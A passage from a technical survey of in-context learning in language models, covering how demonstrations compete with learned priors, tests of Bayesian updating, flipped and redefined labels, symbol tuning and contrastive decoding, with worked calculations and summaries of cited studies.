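Eight disambiguating examples are too few to tell these three cases apart. Si and colleagues never used more than eight, so their result for punctuation is compatible with all three. Current models accept prompts long enough to hold hundreds of short reviews, so the curve beyond eight examples would be easy to measure.

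*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) offers another way to separate the causes. Its formula has separate terms for the prior probability of a task, learning efficiency, and the probability that the task assigns to each example. Low efficiency would stretch the curve to the right, while a low probability per example would limit its height. In experiments with GPT-2 models of different sizes, the formula was as accurate as existing formulas whose terms lack such an interpretation.

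Xie and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of what happens when a model doesn't represent a rule, because they controlled everything their models had seen. They generated about ten million tokens of artificial text from five concepts, each a different pattern of transitions between symbols, and trained small networks on it. When the prompts came from one of these concepts, accuracy rose as the number of examples increased towards 64 and as the examples got longer. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new concepts. It also failed when the training text came from a single concept, so the networks learned from examples only when their training had required them to tell concepts apart.

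A language model's training text is far more varied, and a rule that never appears in it may still combine familiar parts. The earlier control, which tests a particular feature while holding the competing one fixed, is a better guide for that feature. If a model fails this control, more disambiguating examples are unlikely to help.

### Whether models really update by Bayes' rule

All of this assumes that a model's answers change roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) argue in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that they do not. They start with data whose order carries no information, such as flips of the same coin. A Bayesian learner that treats the order as uninformative must make the same prediction whatever order the flips come in.

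The learner's predictions therefore cannot change, on average, when it generates more data itself. Suppose a model sees 50 coin flips and gives the next one a 60% chance of heads. If it then continues the sequence many times, the chance of heads at any later flip should still average 60%, because the generated flips contain no information about the coin. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Falck and colleagues tested it on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. After 50 real flips and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, with GPT-4 the main exception. With 100 generated flips, more of them fell outside that range. Most models also failed the test when the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short descriptions of patients.

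They also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the Bayesian rate as real data accumulated. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, while Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to that rate.

The long sequences are the weaker part of this evidence because, as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, a small chance of error at each step builds up. A model that departs from Bayesian updating on 1% of steps has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps, but labelling a new review takes only one. The failures on shorter sequences are harder to dismiss, and the effects of demonstration order described earlier are further evidence against exact Bayesian updating. Together, these results rule it out as a general account of these models.

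In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that conclusion and ask how much the departures matter. They measure how many extra bits it takes to encode the next symbol using the model's probabilities instead of an ideal Bayesian learner's. After 256 random symbols of two kinds, the extra length was 0.020 bits per symbol for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.011 for a 14-billion-parameter one. These differences are small, since encoding a fair coin flip takes one bit. Chlon and colleagues also prove that a model whose predictions stay this close to the ideal cannot change them greatly when the order of the symbols changes.

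After 256 symbols, almost any sensible method gives similar predictions, including counting how often each symbol has appeared. Chlon and colleagues find that the models are closer to the Bayesian learner than to simple counting mainly when there are few symbols. Their digit sequences also give a model little reason to start with a strong preference, so the models' good performance may not carry over to a prompt in which punctuation competes with sentiment.

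Coin flips can also test a prior. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that every language model they tested favoured heads before seeing any flips. Telling a base model how often the coin landed on heads had little effect, and it typically still gave heads a probability of 60 to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially when the stated figure was 0 or 100%. Showing flips worked better than stating the bias. Three flips noticeably improved the predictions, but even 100 did not make them match the coin's bias exactly.

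The reverse happened with punctuation, where an instruction had more effect than eight examples. A run of flips directly shows the frequency the model should reproduce, whereas with labelled reviews the model has to find the relevant feature itself.

To see how the models updated, Gupta and colleagues gave them 100 flips from a coin whose chance of heads fell from 75% to 25% halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian updating adapted too slowly to match the models' predictions. A version that multiplies the counts of past heads and tails by a discount d before adding each new flip fitted better. The best value of d was 0.88 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.47 for the instruction-tuned version. The weights of all the flips in a long sequence sum to about 1/(1 − d), so the base model in effect used about eight recent flips and the tuned model about two. Tuning had the opposite effect on Mistral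 7B, raising d from 0.69 to 0.91.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that poor priors cause most of the models' errors and that the updates are broadly Bayesian. But a learner that discounts old coin flips gives different answers when the flips are reordered, so the Gupta paper's results agree with the objection from Falck and colleagues more than its title suggests.

Discounting could also produce a plateau. In the coin formula, the prior fades along with the old flips. But suppose a preference stored in the model's weights stayed fixed while the influence of old demonstrations faded. If each new example added 2.2 to the log-odds and d were 0.47, the total evidence could never exceed about 4.1, and no number of examples would overcome a prior of −6. With d at 0.88, the limit would be about 18. This would explain how a model could respond to every example and still keep its preference, but no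 experiment has shown that feature preferences work this way.

### Weighing rules or copying examples

A model's answers could follow a Bayesian curve without the model inferring any rule. The dispute over this has centred on a task from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*. They arranged sixteen unrelated words in a grid and generated a long list by moving repeatedly from one word to a neighbouring one. They gave the model only the list, but as the list grew, the model's internal representations of the words came to mirror the grid's layout. The model might have inferred the layout and used it to predict the next word.

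*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) gives a simpler explanation. Induction circuits are parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. In this task that prediction is always valid because consecutive words are neighbours. Disabling the attention heads that make up these circuits substantially reduced the model's performance.

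Kowalyshyn and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by giving Llama 3.1 8B lists from a grid mixed in different proportions with lists from a ring, in which every word has two neighbours. When half the text came from each source, they could read both layouts from the model's activations, in separate directions. They argue that copying alone should have produced a single blend. They also took the average difference between the model's activations on grid and ring lists and added it to the activations on new ring lists. This moved the predictions about 45% of the way towards those for a grid, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

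Two of their other results are less convincing. The model needed more text to learn the grid than the ring, which they attribute to a prior against complex structures, since a grid has 24 connections and a ring only 16. But a random walk on a ring returns to recent words more often, which would also make the ring easier to learn by copying. In another experiment, they replaced the model's late-stage activations at the end of a ring list with those from a grid list. The model then favoured grid neighbours, including pairs that had never occurred in the ring list. However, those pairs had probably occurred in the grid list, so the inserted activations may have contained an answer the model had already found by copying. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that both mechanisms operate together, which fits the evidence better than either explanation alone.

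A model that copies would label a new review by finding the most similar demonstration and reusing its label. It would also improve with more demonstrations, so a good fit to the curve from Bigelow and colleagues does not show that a model is weighing rules. The two mechanisms should differ most when the model does not represent the intended rule. Choosing among familiar rules would then fail no matter how many examples the prompt contained, but copying would still correctly label any review that closely resembled a demonstration with the same label.

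## Flipped labels and the claim that examples cannot change what a label means

A prompt can oppose a model's prior in two ways. The labels can follow a different feature, such as topic when the model prefers sentiment. Or they can follow sentiment with the label words swapped, so that "negative" marks the favorable reviews. The two prompts below contain the same four reviews.

```
ANOTHER FEATURE
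Input: Lovely movie.             Label: 1
Input: Awful pizza.              Label: 0
Input: A tedious thriller.       Label: 1
Input: Hot soup, kind waiter.    Label: 0

FLIPPED LABELS
Input: Lovely movie.             Label: negative
Input: Awful pizza.              Label: positive
Input: A tedious thriller.       Label: positive
Input: Hot soup, kind waiter.    Label: negative
```

In the topic prompt, the labels 1 and 0 mean little by themselves, and the model has to overcome its preference for sentiment. In the flipped prompt, the model can use the feature it already prefers, but it has to override what "negative" means almost everywhere in its training text. A model could succeed at one and fail at the other. Eight disambiguating examples made text-davinci-002 follow topic almost perfectly, but that doesn't show whether flipped examples would make it call a good film "negative".

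Flipped labels are easy to score in a two-class task because the usual and flipped meanings give different answers for every input. If a model's accuracy by the true labels is 30%, it follows the flipped labels on the other 70%. Some papers report the 30% and others the 70%, so whether a low score means the model followed the flipped labels depends on the paper.

### The argument that examples only identify a task

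Some researchers doubt that demonstrations can change what a label means at all. Their argument has four steps:

1. Replacing the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones barely lowers accuracy.
2. So the model doesn't use the pairing of inputs with labels.
3. So it learns no new mapping from the demonstrations and only recognises a task it already knows.
4. So its prior about what each label means stands, whatever the demonstrations show.

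The evidence on random labels comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which tested six language models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Random labels lowered most models' performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

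Other changes lowered accuracy more. When Min and colleagues replaced the demonstrated inputs with unrelated sentences, accuracy usually fell by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The demonstrations apparently helped by showing what the inputs look like, which answers are available, and how inputs and answers alternate in the text.

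Min and colleagues' conclusion is more careful than the four-step argument. They write that if learning means picking up how inputs are paired with labels, their findings suggest that models don't learn new tasks from a prompt. If learning also includes adapting to the format and the kind of input, models do learn. They also mention exceptions, such as a financial dataset on which random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by nearly 14 points.

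Even without the exceptions, a model's accuracy with random labels is weak evidence that it ignores labels. A Bayesian learner that expects 10% of labels to be wrong would multiply the odds in favour of the usual meaning by 9 for each label that fits that meaning, and divide them by 9 for each label that doesn't. In a two-class task, about half of 16 random labels will fit. If exactly half do, the odds end where they started. The learner would then keep the usual meaning of "positive" and answer as accurately as before, although it had used every label.

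Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong, which make a better test. With these labels, GPT-J lost nearly 10 points on classification, while MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with extra training on prompts full of demonstrations, kept 92% of the benefit it got from correctly labelled ones. So the pairing of inputs with labels had little effect on some small models. But several of the datasets had more than two classes, where labels can all be wrong without following a consistent rule, so the models did not always have a new mapping to learn.

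### Evidence that models use the labels

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguish task recognition, in which a model identifies a familiar task from the inputs and labels and applies what it already knows, from task learning, in which it learns from the examples which labels go with which inputs. They tested base models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families on 16 datasets under three conditions. With correct labels, a model can use both abilities. With random labels, it can use only task recognition, and with abstract labels, such as numbers in a prompt that doesn't describe the task, it can use only task learning.

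Accuracy rose with larger models and longer prompts when the labels were abstract, but stayed roughly flat when they were random. Davinci (175 billion parameters) and the largest OPT model tested (66 billion) needed only 16 examples with numbers as labels to match their accuracy with the correct words. Small models hardly improved, however many examples they had. This helps explain the earlier result from Min and colleagues, whose experiments included only one model with more than 13 billion parameters, GPT-3.

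Even numeric labels are not entirely neutral. Pan and colleagues noticed that models associate "0" with negative, so they reassigned the numbers at random for each prompt. If Si and colleagues always marked positive reviews 1, the digits may have added a little to the sentiment preference they measured. Calibration wouldn't remove this effect, because it corrects a general preference for one label, not a link between that label and one kind of review.

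Abstract labels only rename a familiar distinction. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might succeed by matching the examples to a concept from its training, which would make task learning an advanced form of task recognition. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

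Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, tested models on a task whose answers could not have been in any training text. They collected private messages that two of them had exchanged and tested whether models could tell who had written each one. All but one of the models beat chance, and larger models did better. Training may have taught a model how writing styles differ in general, but only the demonstrations could show which style belonged to which person.

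Kossen and colleagues also repeated the random-label test by measuring label probabilities, which are more sensitive than accuracy, for every number of demonstrations that fit in the prompt. Accuracy depends only on which label has the highest probability, so a model whose probability for the right label falls from 99% to 60% still counts as correct. Where a model could do the task at all, random labels almost always made its probabilities worse, and the effect grew as the prompt got longer. The largest model, Llama 2 70B, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks.

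These results refute the claims that models ignore the pairing and can't learn a new one. They don't show whether demonstrations can reverse a label's meaning when that meaning is already strong.

### Demonstrations that reverse a label's meaning

When Kossen and colleagues flipped the labels, the models they highlight followed the flipped labels well above chance. But the models' predictions remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and adding demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing the gap. This plateau is therefore mainly in the probabilities, and a model can reach it while still giving the flipped answer most of the time.

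For comparison, Kossen and colleagues used the labels "A" and "B", which have no obvious connection with either class. Models learned both ways of assigning them to the classes equally well, more slowly than they learned the usual label words but faster than the flipped ones. An instruction explaining the flip helped at first but made no difference once the prompt contained enough examples.

Kossen and colleagues conclude that preferences from training have a lasting effect that demonstrations cannot overcome. Their evidence supports this only for prompts of up to a few thousand tokens, the most that Llama 2 and similar models accepted. A curve that looks flat near that limit might still be rising slowly.

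Another of their results suggests how a real ceiling could arise. They switched from ordinary to flipped labels halfway through a prompt, and also tried the opposite order. Both prompts contained equal numbers of ordinary and flipped labels, but the models' predictions leaned towards whichever kind came last. This resembles the discounting of old coin flips that Gupta and colleagues found. Such discounting could produce a ceiling if the prior itself doesn't fade.

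### Model size and instruction tuning

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per class and flipped an increasing share of the labels. They scored answers by the true labels, so a model that perfectly followed fully flipped examples would score close to zero. Text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 90.3% with ordinary labels to 22.5% with every label flipped.

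Some of the remaining 22.5% comes from ordinary mistakes, which a reversal turns into correct answers. If the model had reversed every answer it normally gives, it would have scored 9.7%. Suppose that it reversed a fraction q of its usual answers, whether they were right or wrong. Then

0.225 = (1 − q) × 0.903 + q × 0.097

and q is about 0.84. By this estimate, the demonstrations changed the meaning of the labels on roughly five inputs in six.

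Even with every label flipped, the accuracy of the GPT-3 base models fell only to about 50%. They stopped using the labels' usual meanings but did not adopt the flipped ones. The accuracy of PaLM, a base model from Google, fell as low as 31%, while that of its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell below chance.

Wei and colleagues conclude that the ability to override a label's meaning emerges with model size. The best evidence comes from PaLM, whose three versions, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, had the same training data. The comparison between OpenAI's models is weaker evidence. Davinci has 175 billion parameters, but Wei and colleagues count it as a small model because it behaves like one, which makes the argument partly circular. Text-davinci-002 was also trained on different text, so something other than size could explain why it followed the flipped labels and davinci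 did not.

Later work supports the trend but not a sharp threshold. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the test on other model families with 16 examples, and larger models were again more easily influenced by flipped labels. Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that small models don't change their predictions, because the small models they tested did.

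Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, found that even models with about a billion parameters respond to flipped labels. Some of these were state-space models, which carry forward a running summary of the text instead of looking back at each earlier word. The researchers flipped the labels of both the demonstrations and the test inputs, and every model scored higher with demonstrations than without. This is weaker than a full override, because a model that starts with the usual meanings scores far below chance by the flipped labels. It can improve a lot and still give the usual answer more often than not.

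Instruction tuning had opposite effects on two of the tests by Wei and colleagues. It improved learning when the labels were "Foo" and "Bar", where Flan-PaLM 8B beat PaLM 8B by 9.6 percentage points. With flipped labels, tuning made the models worse. The tuned models could evidently learn from the pairing of inputs with labels, so the familiar meaning of the words was probably the obstacle. The effect probably depends on the tuning data, since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned but reversed its answers more fully than any version of PaLM.

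### Hundreds of flipped examples

Newer models accept prompts long enough to test whether the plateau lasts. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro up to about 2,000 demonstrations from a dataset of financial sentences. They rotated the dataset's three labels, so that negative sentences were labelled "neutral", neutral ones "positive" and positive ones "negative".

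With few demonstrations, accuracy was much lower on the rotated labels than on the ordinary ones. As Agarwal and colleagues added more, it rose dramatically and approached the accuracy for ordinary labels. The model's confidence in its answers fell at first, then rose sharply and levelled off near its value for ordinary labels. The gap that Kossen and colleagues considered permanent had nearly closed. This model could therefore learn the rotated labels on this dataset, but it needed more demonstrations than for the ordinary ones.

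Rotating three labels also rules out a shortcut that works with two, where the model can find its usual answer and give the other one. With three labels, there are two other answers to choose from, so the model has to learn which label replaces which.

This evidence still comes from only one dataset and one model, released in February 2024. Camassa and Shiller provide indirect evidence about 2026 models by testing what happens when instructions and examples conflict. A few contradictory replies often overrode the user's instruction, so current models can respond strongly to very few examples. However, repeating a fixed phrase is easier than reversing the meaning of a word for each new input.

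### An override rate that can only be zero

A more recent study of smaller models reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, using up to eight demonstrations. The main result is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, from which Krishna Kumar concludes that a few demonstrations cannot override the meanings of labels in models of this size. The definition is

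override rate = P( answer = true label, and answer = flipped label )

Because the flipped label always differs from the true one, the rate at which answers match both is zero for every possible model, including one that reverses every label perfectly.

The informative figure is how often the answer matches the flipped label. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The last three columns are for prompts with eight flipped demonstrations, and the last of these is 100 minus the sum of the other two.

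| Dataset | Number of labels | Accuracy without demonstrations | Gave true label | Gave flipped label | Gave another label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 2 | 90.4 | 47.4 | 52.6 | 0 |
| IMDB (sentiment) | 2 | 92.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 0 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 2 | 40.6 | 71.6 | 28.4 | 0 |
| MNLI (natural language inference) | 3 | 60.9 | 58.9 | 27.0 | 14.1 |
| AG News (topic) | 4 | 76.0 | 43.9 | 20.8 | 35.3 |

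On the sentiment task, eight demonstrations reduced the share of reviews given the usual answer from more than 90% to about half. The model may have been close to undecided about each review, or it may have followed the flipped labels in some prompts and the usual ones in others. The averages can't distinguish these possibilities, but neither fits the claim that the prior remained intact.

The change was also still growing as flipped demonstrations were added. One lowered accuracy on sentiment by 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered it by more than 40. This looks like the early part of the curve that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to flipped labels in Llama 3.1 8B. Every prompt also began with an instruction to classify the review as "POS" or "NEG", which favours the usual meanings, so the demonstrations had to overcome the instruction as well as the prior.

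Results on the other datasets give more support to Krishna Kumar's claim. On AG News, the model gave the flipped label on 20.8% of inputs, less than the 25% expected from guessing. The demonstrations made the model less accurate without teaching it the new mapping.

On QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing, demonstrations with entirely wrong labels raised its accuracy from 40.6% to 71.6%. Task recognition predicts this, since the demonstrations could still show what kind of task it was. A simpler possibility is that the model strongly preferred one of the two labels, which may explain the score below 50%, and that seeing both labels in the prompt reduced this preference.

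### When demonstrated labels displace the right answer

Labels in a prompt can also have too much influence. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, tested six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on simple tasks, such as deciding whether a description fits a dog or a cat. With balanced labels, the models classified 51 to 86% of the dog descriptions correctly. When all eight demonstrations had the label "cat", every model classified 12% or less of them correctly.

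The failure may be rational. "Always answer cat" fits eight identical labels perfectly, and Liu accepts that a Bayesian learner would treat them as strong evidence for that rule. But one demonstration can make a surprisingly large difference. Qwen3-8B classified 42% of the dog descriptions correctly when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none when all eight were.

A single corrective demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% if it came last, but had no effect if it came first. Liu therefore recommends ending a prompt with a correctly labelled example of a different class. But this test used only dog descriptions, so a model that repeated the last label would also have scored 100%. Zhao and colleagues documented a preference for recent labels, so following the advice may replace the original bias with a bias toward the last label.

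Liu then mixed the invented labels "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb" within a single prompt. The models gave these five words 42 to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that this contradicts the Bayesian account, because varied nonsense labels identify no concept and so should leave the usual answer available. But a model that predicts documents should also favor another nonsense word, because "dog" would be an odd continuation of a text where every label so far is invented.

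Measurements inside the models give stronger evidence that the labels displaced a correct answer. Liu converted the activations at each layer of Llama 3.2 1B into a provisional answer. This answer was correct almost 100% of the time in the middle layers, even when every demonstration was labeled "cat", but the last layers changed it to "cat". In Pythia-1B, Liu replaced some attention activations in three layers with those from a prompt with balanced labels. This raised the probability of "dog" from 4.8% to 43.1%, almost the same as with the balanced prompt itself.

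A few demonstrations can displace a correct answer completely, yet eight flipped ones moved Llama 3.1 8B only about halfway toward the flipped labels on sentiment. One explanation is that a model quickly learns which words can serve as answers but needs more examples to connect each word with a new kind of input. This would also explain why Min and colleagues found that replacing the label words hurt performance more than shuffling the labels. In the flipped-label tests, the answer words stay the same, so only the slower kind of learning can help the model adapt.

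### Training a model to rely on its examples

When demonstrations are not enough, a developer can train the model further. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) did this with Flan-PaLM in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, using prompts from 22 datasets. They removed the instructions and replaced the label words with arbitrary symbols chosen from about 30,000. A model can't guess the task from a label such as "foo", so it has to work it out from how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels.

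Symbol tuning included no flipped labels, but it improved performance on them. The share of answers that followed the flipped labels rose by 26.5 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter model, 33.7 in the 62-billion one and 34.0 in the 540-billion one. However, the models had scored far below chance before tuning, and their average scores afterward were not significantly above it. The tuned models clearly followed the flipped labels only on some datasets. On average, they relied less on the labels' old meanings but did not fully adopt the new ones, at least in prompts with four examples per class.

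It also lowered the smallest model's score by 6 to 7 points on tasks with ordinary labels, while the larger models gained slightly. Wei, Hou and colleagues suggest that the small model overfitted and lost some of its prior knowledge, which is useful when labels are ordinary.

Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, trained a model on the user's own task instead. They fine-tuned it on prompts that each contained several labelled examples, then included examples in the prompt again when testing. On 23 difficult reasoning tasks with 30 labelled examples each, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 scored 72.3% with this method, compared with 64.6% with examples in the prompt but no fine-tuning and 62.6% with ordinary fine-tuning.

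The same method averaged 86.4% on the 11 tasks that Wei, Hou and colleagues had used to evaluate symbol tuning, compared with 84.4% for a symbol-tuned model twenty times as large. These are ordinary tasks, so the averages don't measure how well the method overrides a prior. The method should help override one, because training on the user's labels can change the preference in the weights, while demonstrations can only outweigh it. However, it requires a separate training run for each new task.

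### Amplifying the evidence at decoding time

Contrastive decoding leaves the weights alone and changes how the model's probabilities become an answer. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Input-Label Mapping in In-Context Learning with Contrastive Decoding*, run the model on two prompts. One contains the real demonstrations c. The other, c⁻, keeps the labels in place but pairs each with an input from a different class. The method then favours answers that are more probable under the real demonstrations:

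new probability of y ∝ p(y | c, x) × [ p(y | c, x) / p(y | c⁻, x) ]^α

The constant α sets the strength of the correction. Peng and colleagues use α = 1.

Log-odds show why this might help against a strong prior. Suppose that there are two labels, that the prior contributes b to the log-odds of the intended answer, and that the pairing in the demonstrations contributes e. The real prompt gives b + e. If the mismatched prompt exactly reverses the evidence, it gives b − e. The corrected log-odds are then

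(1 + α)(b + e) − α(b − e) = b + (1 + 2α)e

With α = 1, the evidence counts three times and the prior once. For a flipped-label prompt with b = −6 and e = 2.5, ordinary decoding gives log-odds of −3.5, or a 3% probability of the flipped answer, while contrastive decoding gives +1.5, or 82%. Here the mismatched prompt would consist of correctly labelled reviews, since swapping the inputs undoes the flip.

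Peng and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets with ordinary labels, where the prior and the demonstrations usually agree. Base models with up to 8 billion parameters gained an average of about 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points. Accuracy on two-label sentiment classification hardly changed because most of the models already scored above 90%. The largest gains were in telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where Llama 3.2 1B rose from 72.8% to 84.9%.

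The calculation for flipped labels is therefore a prediction, not a measured result. It also requires the pairing to have at least a small effect on the model. If the pairing has no effect on a small model, e is zero, the two prompts give the same probabilities, and the correction has no difference to amplify.

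## Redefined words and images that contradict expectation

Changing what a label means takes a set of demonstrations, but a prompt can redefine an ordinary word in one sentence. The old meaning may then make the model less likely to use the new one, or lead it to use the old one instead. Suppose a model gives the new meaning a probability of 90%, but would give it 99.9% if the word had no other meaning. This drop is called interference, and a test of accuracy would miss it because the answer is still right. If the probability drops to 40% and the model uses the old meaning, the result is a failure.

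### How much the old meaning interferes

Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, measured interference with a method modelled on the Stroop task. In that task, people name the ink colour of a printed word, and they are slower when the word names a different colour. The prompts for language models look roughly like this:

```
CONFLICT
In this glossary, "doctor" means "forest".
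Going by the glossary, a word related to "doctor" is

CONTROL
In this glossary, "class" means "forest".
Going by the glossary, a word related to "class" is
```

In both prompts the intended answer is "forest" and the rival is "hospital", but only "doctor" suggests hospitals. The score for each prompt is the log-odds between the two answers:

S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

interference = average S over several neutral words − S with "doctor"

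For Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, S was 8.03 under conflict and averaged 16.64 over six neutral control words, so the interference was 8.61. Since these are natural logarithms, "forest" was about 17 million times as probable as "hospital" in the control and about 3,100 times as probable under conflict. The familiar meaning of "doctor" cut this ratio by a factor of about 5,500, but "forest", which fits the defined meaning, was still far more probable. The same interference would have caused a failure if S in the control had been below 8.61.

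A large margin doesn't prove that the model understood the definition. The model may partly be repeating a recent word, since "forest" appears in the prompt and "hospital" does not. But this advantage exists in both prompts, so it should largely cancel out of the interference score.

Wang tested 176 redefinitions, each in four phrasings, on 11 base and instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Average interference ranged from 1.31 to 2.71 across the models, which corresponds to dividing the odds by roughly 4 to 15. The instruction-tuned version showed less interference than the base version in the three pairs with 7 or 9 billion parameters, but more in the two smaller pairs.

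Wang also measured the strength of each prior by asking for a related word without giving any definition. The more a model favoured "hospital" over "forest" in this test, the more interference it usually showed once "doctor" was redefined. The last column below gives the extra interference per unit of log-odds in favour of the familiar answer.

| Kind of redefinition | Example | Average interference | Extra interference per unit of prior |
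|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | "apple" means river | 3.97 | 0.202 |
| Word with several senses | "jaguar" means car | 2.66 | 0.150 |
| Technical term | "thread" means process | 2.54 | 0.185 |
| Opposite | "small" means big | 1.16 | 0.026 |

These slopes are far below 1. If a definition added a fixed amount to the log-odds, as examples do in the formula from Bigelow and colleagues, a prior one unit stronger would lower the margin by one unit. Here it lowered the margin by at most 0.2, so a definition seems to cancel most of the prior instead of just outweighing it. But if "hospital" is the likelier word in any prompt, it also gains in the control, which reduces the slope and may explain part of the gap.

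For opposites, the slope was too small to distinguish from zero. This may be because "small" is already associated with "big", so the familiar word supports both answers. Wang also asked for "a synonym of" the word in the opposites prompts and "a word related to" it in the others, so the difference may come from the wording.

### Restoring the new meaning inside a model

Activation patching copies some of a model's activations from one prompt into its processing of another. Wang used it to find which parts of the control prompt would restore the lost margin. The experiment covered five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and redefined words only as their opposites, such as "small" defined as "big".

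Wang copied activations at three positions: the word being defined, its new meaning in the definition, and the word in the later question. Copying all three restored 92% to 106% of the lost margin. Copying the best pair, which left out the new meaning, restored 59% to 89% at the same layer.

Some of this recovery is unsurprising, because the defined word and the question word are the only words that differ between the two prompts, and replacing their activations early in the network is almost the same as replacing the words. The new meaning, "big", is a better test because it appears in both prompts. When Wang took the activation for that word from a different item and kept the other two, recovery fell in all 142 cases.

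The scores of the two answers show why. In the base version of Gemma-2-2B, the matching patch lowered the rival's score by 3.72 and raised the target's by 0.17. The mismatched patch lowered the rival's score by 6.02, but it also lowered the target's by 8.04. Suppressing the familiar meaning is not enough if the model also loses the new one. However, the mismatched activation usually came from a different word, such as "cold" instead of "big", so the test doesn't show whether the target's score fell because the model lost the link to "small" or because the patch inserted the wrong word. Prior strength also did not predict interference for opposites, so the patching results can't explain why it did for the other kinds.

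### When the familiar meaning wins

Outright failures still occur in larger models. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on 30 short problems in logic and circuit design. In Boolean notation, AB normally means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". One prompt redefined AB to mean A + B, and the models had to simplify AB + A′B.

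With the new definition, the expression becomes (A + B) + (A′ + B), which is always true because A or A′ must hold. With the usual definition, it simplifies to B. ChatGPT and Gemini answered B, while Claude applied the new definition.

On the problems that redefined an operator or a circuit component, Claude and ChatGPT scored 85.7% and Gemini 71.4%. Those scores match six, six and five correct answers out of seven, or four errors in total. Four errors are enough to show that the failure still happens, but too few to estimate how often.

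Claude's failure is also debatable. The prompt defined a NAND gate as one that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which describes an AND gate. Claude rejected this and used the standard definition. Thota and colleagues count this as ignoring a definition, but a user who writes such a sentence may have made a mistake. Refusing to follow a redefinition is good evidence of a strong prior only if the redefinition is clearly deliberate.

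Earlier tests suggested that larger models fail more. One task in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit. Every model series beat chance at its smallest size, but more than half, including PaLM, were at or below chance at their largest. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) describes a similar pattern in Python code that swaps two built-in functions, `len` and `print`. Large models preferred a continuation that used the functions in the usual way, which was wrong after the swap.

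In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) assigned new values to physical constants and units of measure. Larger models fell back on the memorized values more often and were more confident in their wrong answers. Changing the prompt affected how often this happened but did not prevent it.

This seems to contradict the results on flipped labels, where larger versions of PaLM overrode the labels' usual meanings more fully. The amount of evidence may explain the difference, since the flipped-label prompts contained 16 examples per class, whereas a redefinition is a single statement. A larger model may have a stronger prior about π and also learn faster from examples, in which case larger models would do worse with little evidence but better with a lot. Researchers could test this by giving models of several sizes the same redefinition, followed by a growing number of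 worked examples.

A later sentence could also undo the redefinitions that Goworek and Dubossarsky gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. If "letter" stood for "mouse", for instance, the model would complete "The cat chased the tiny gray" with "letter". The instruction alone raised the average probability of the substituted word from 0% to 59%. Adding a sentence that used "letter" in its ordinary sense weakened this effect, while adding one that called the animal by its usual name, "mouse", reversed it.

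That reversal is not clearly an error, because the instruction only covered how to read "letter". A model could follow it and still write "mouse" when referring to a mouse.

### Pictures with an unfamiliar answer

An image can also conflict with a prior. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested five models that accept images and text on altered pictures, such as a puma with five legs, using questions like "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models answered correctly for all the original pictures but only about 25% of the altered ones. The correct answer was always "yes" for the originals and "no" for the altered pictures, so a general preference for "yes" could explain part of the gap.

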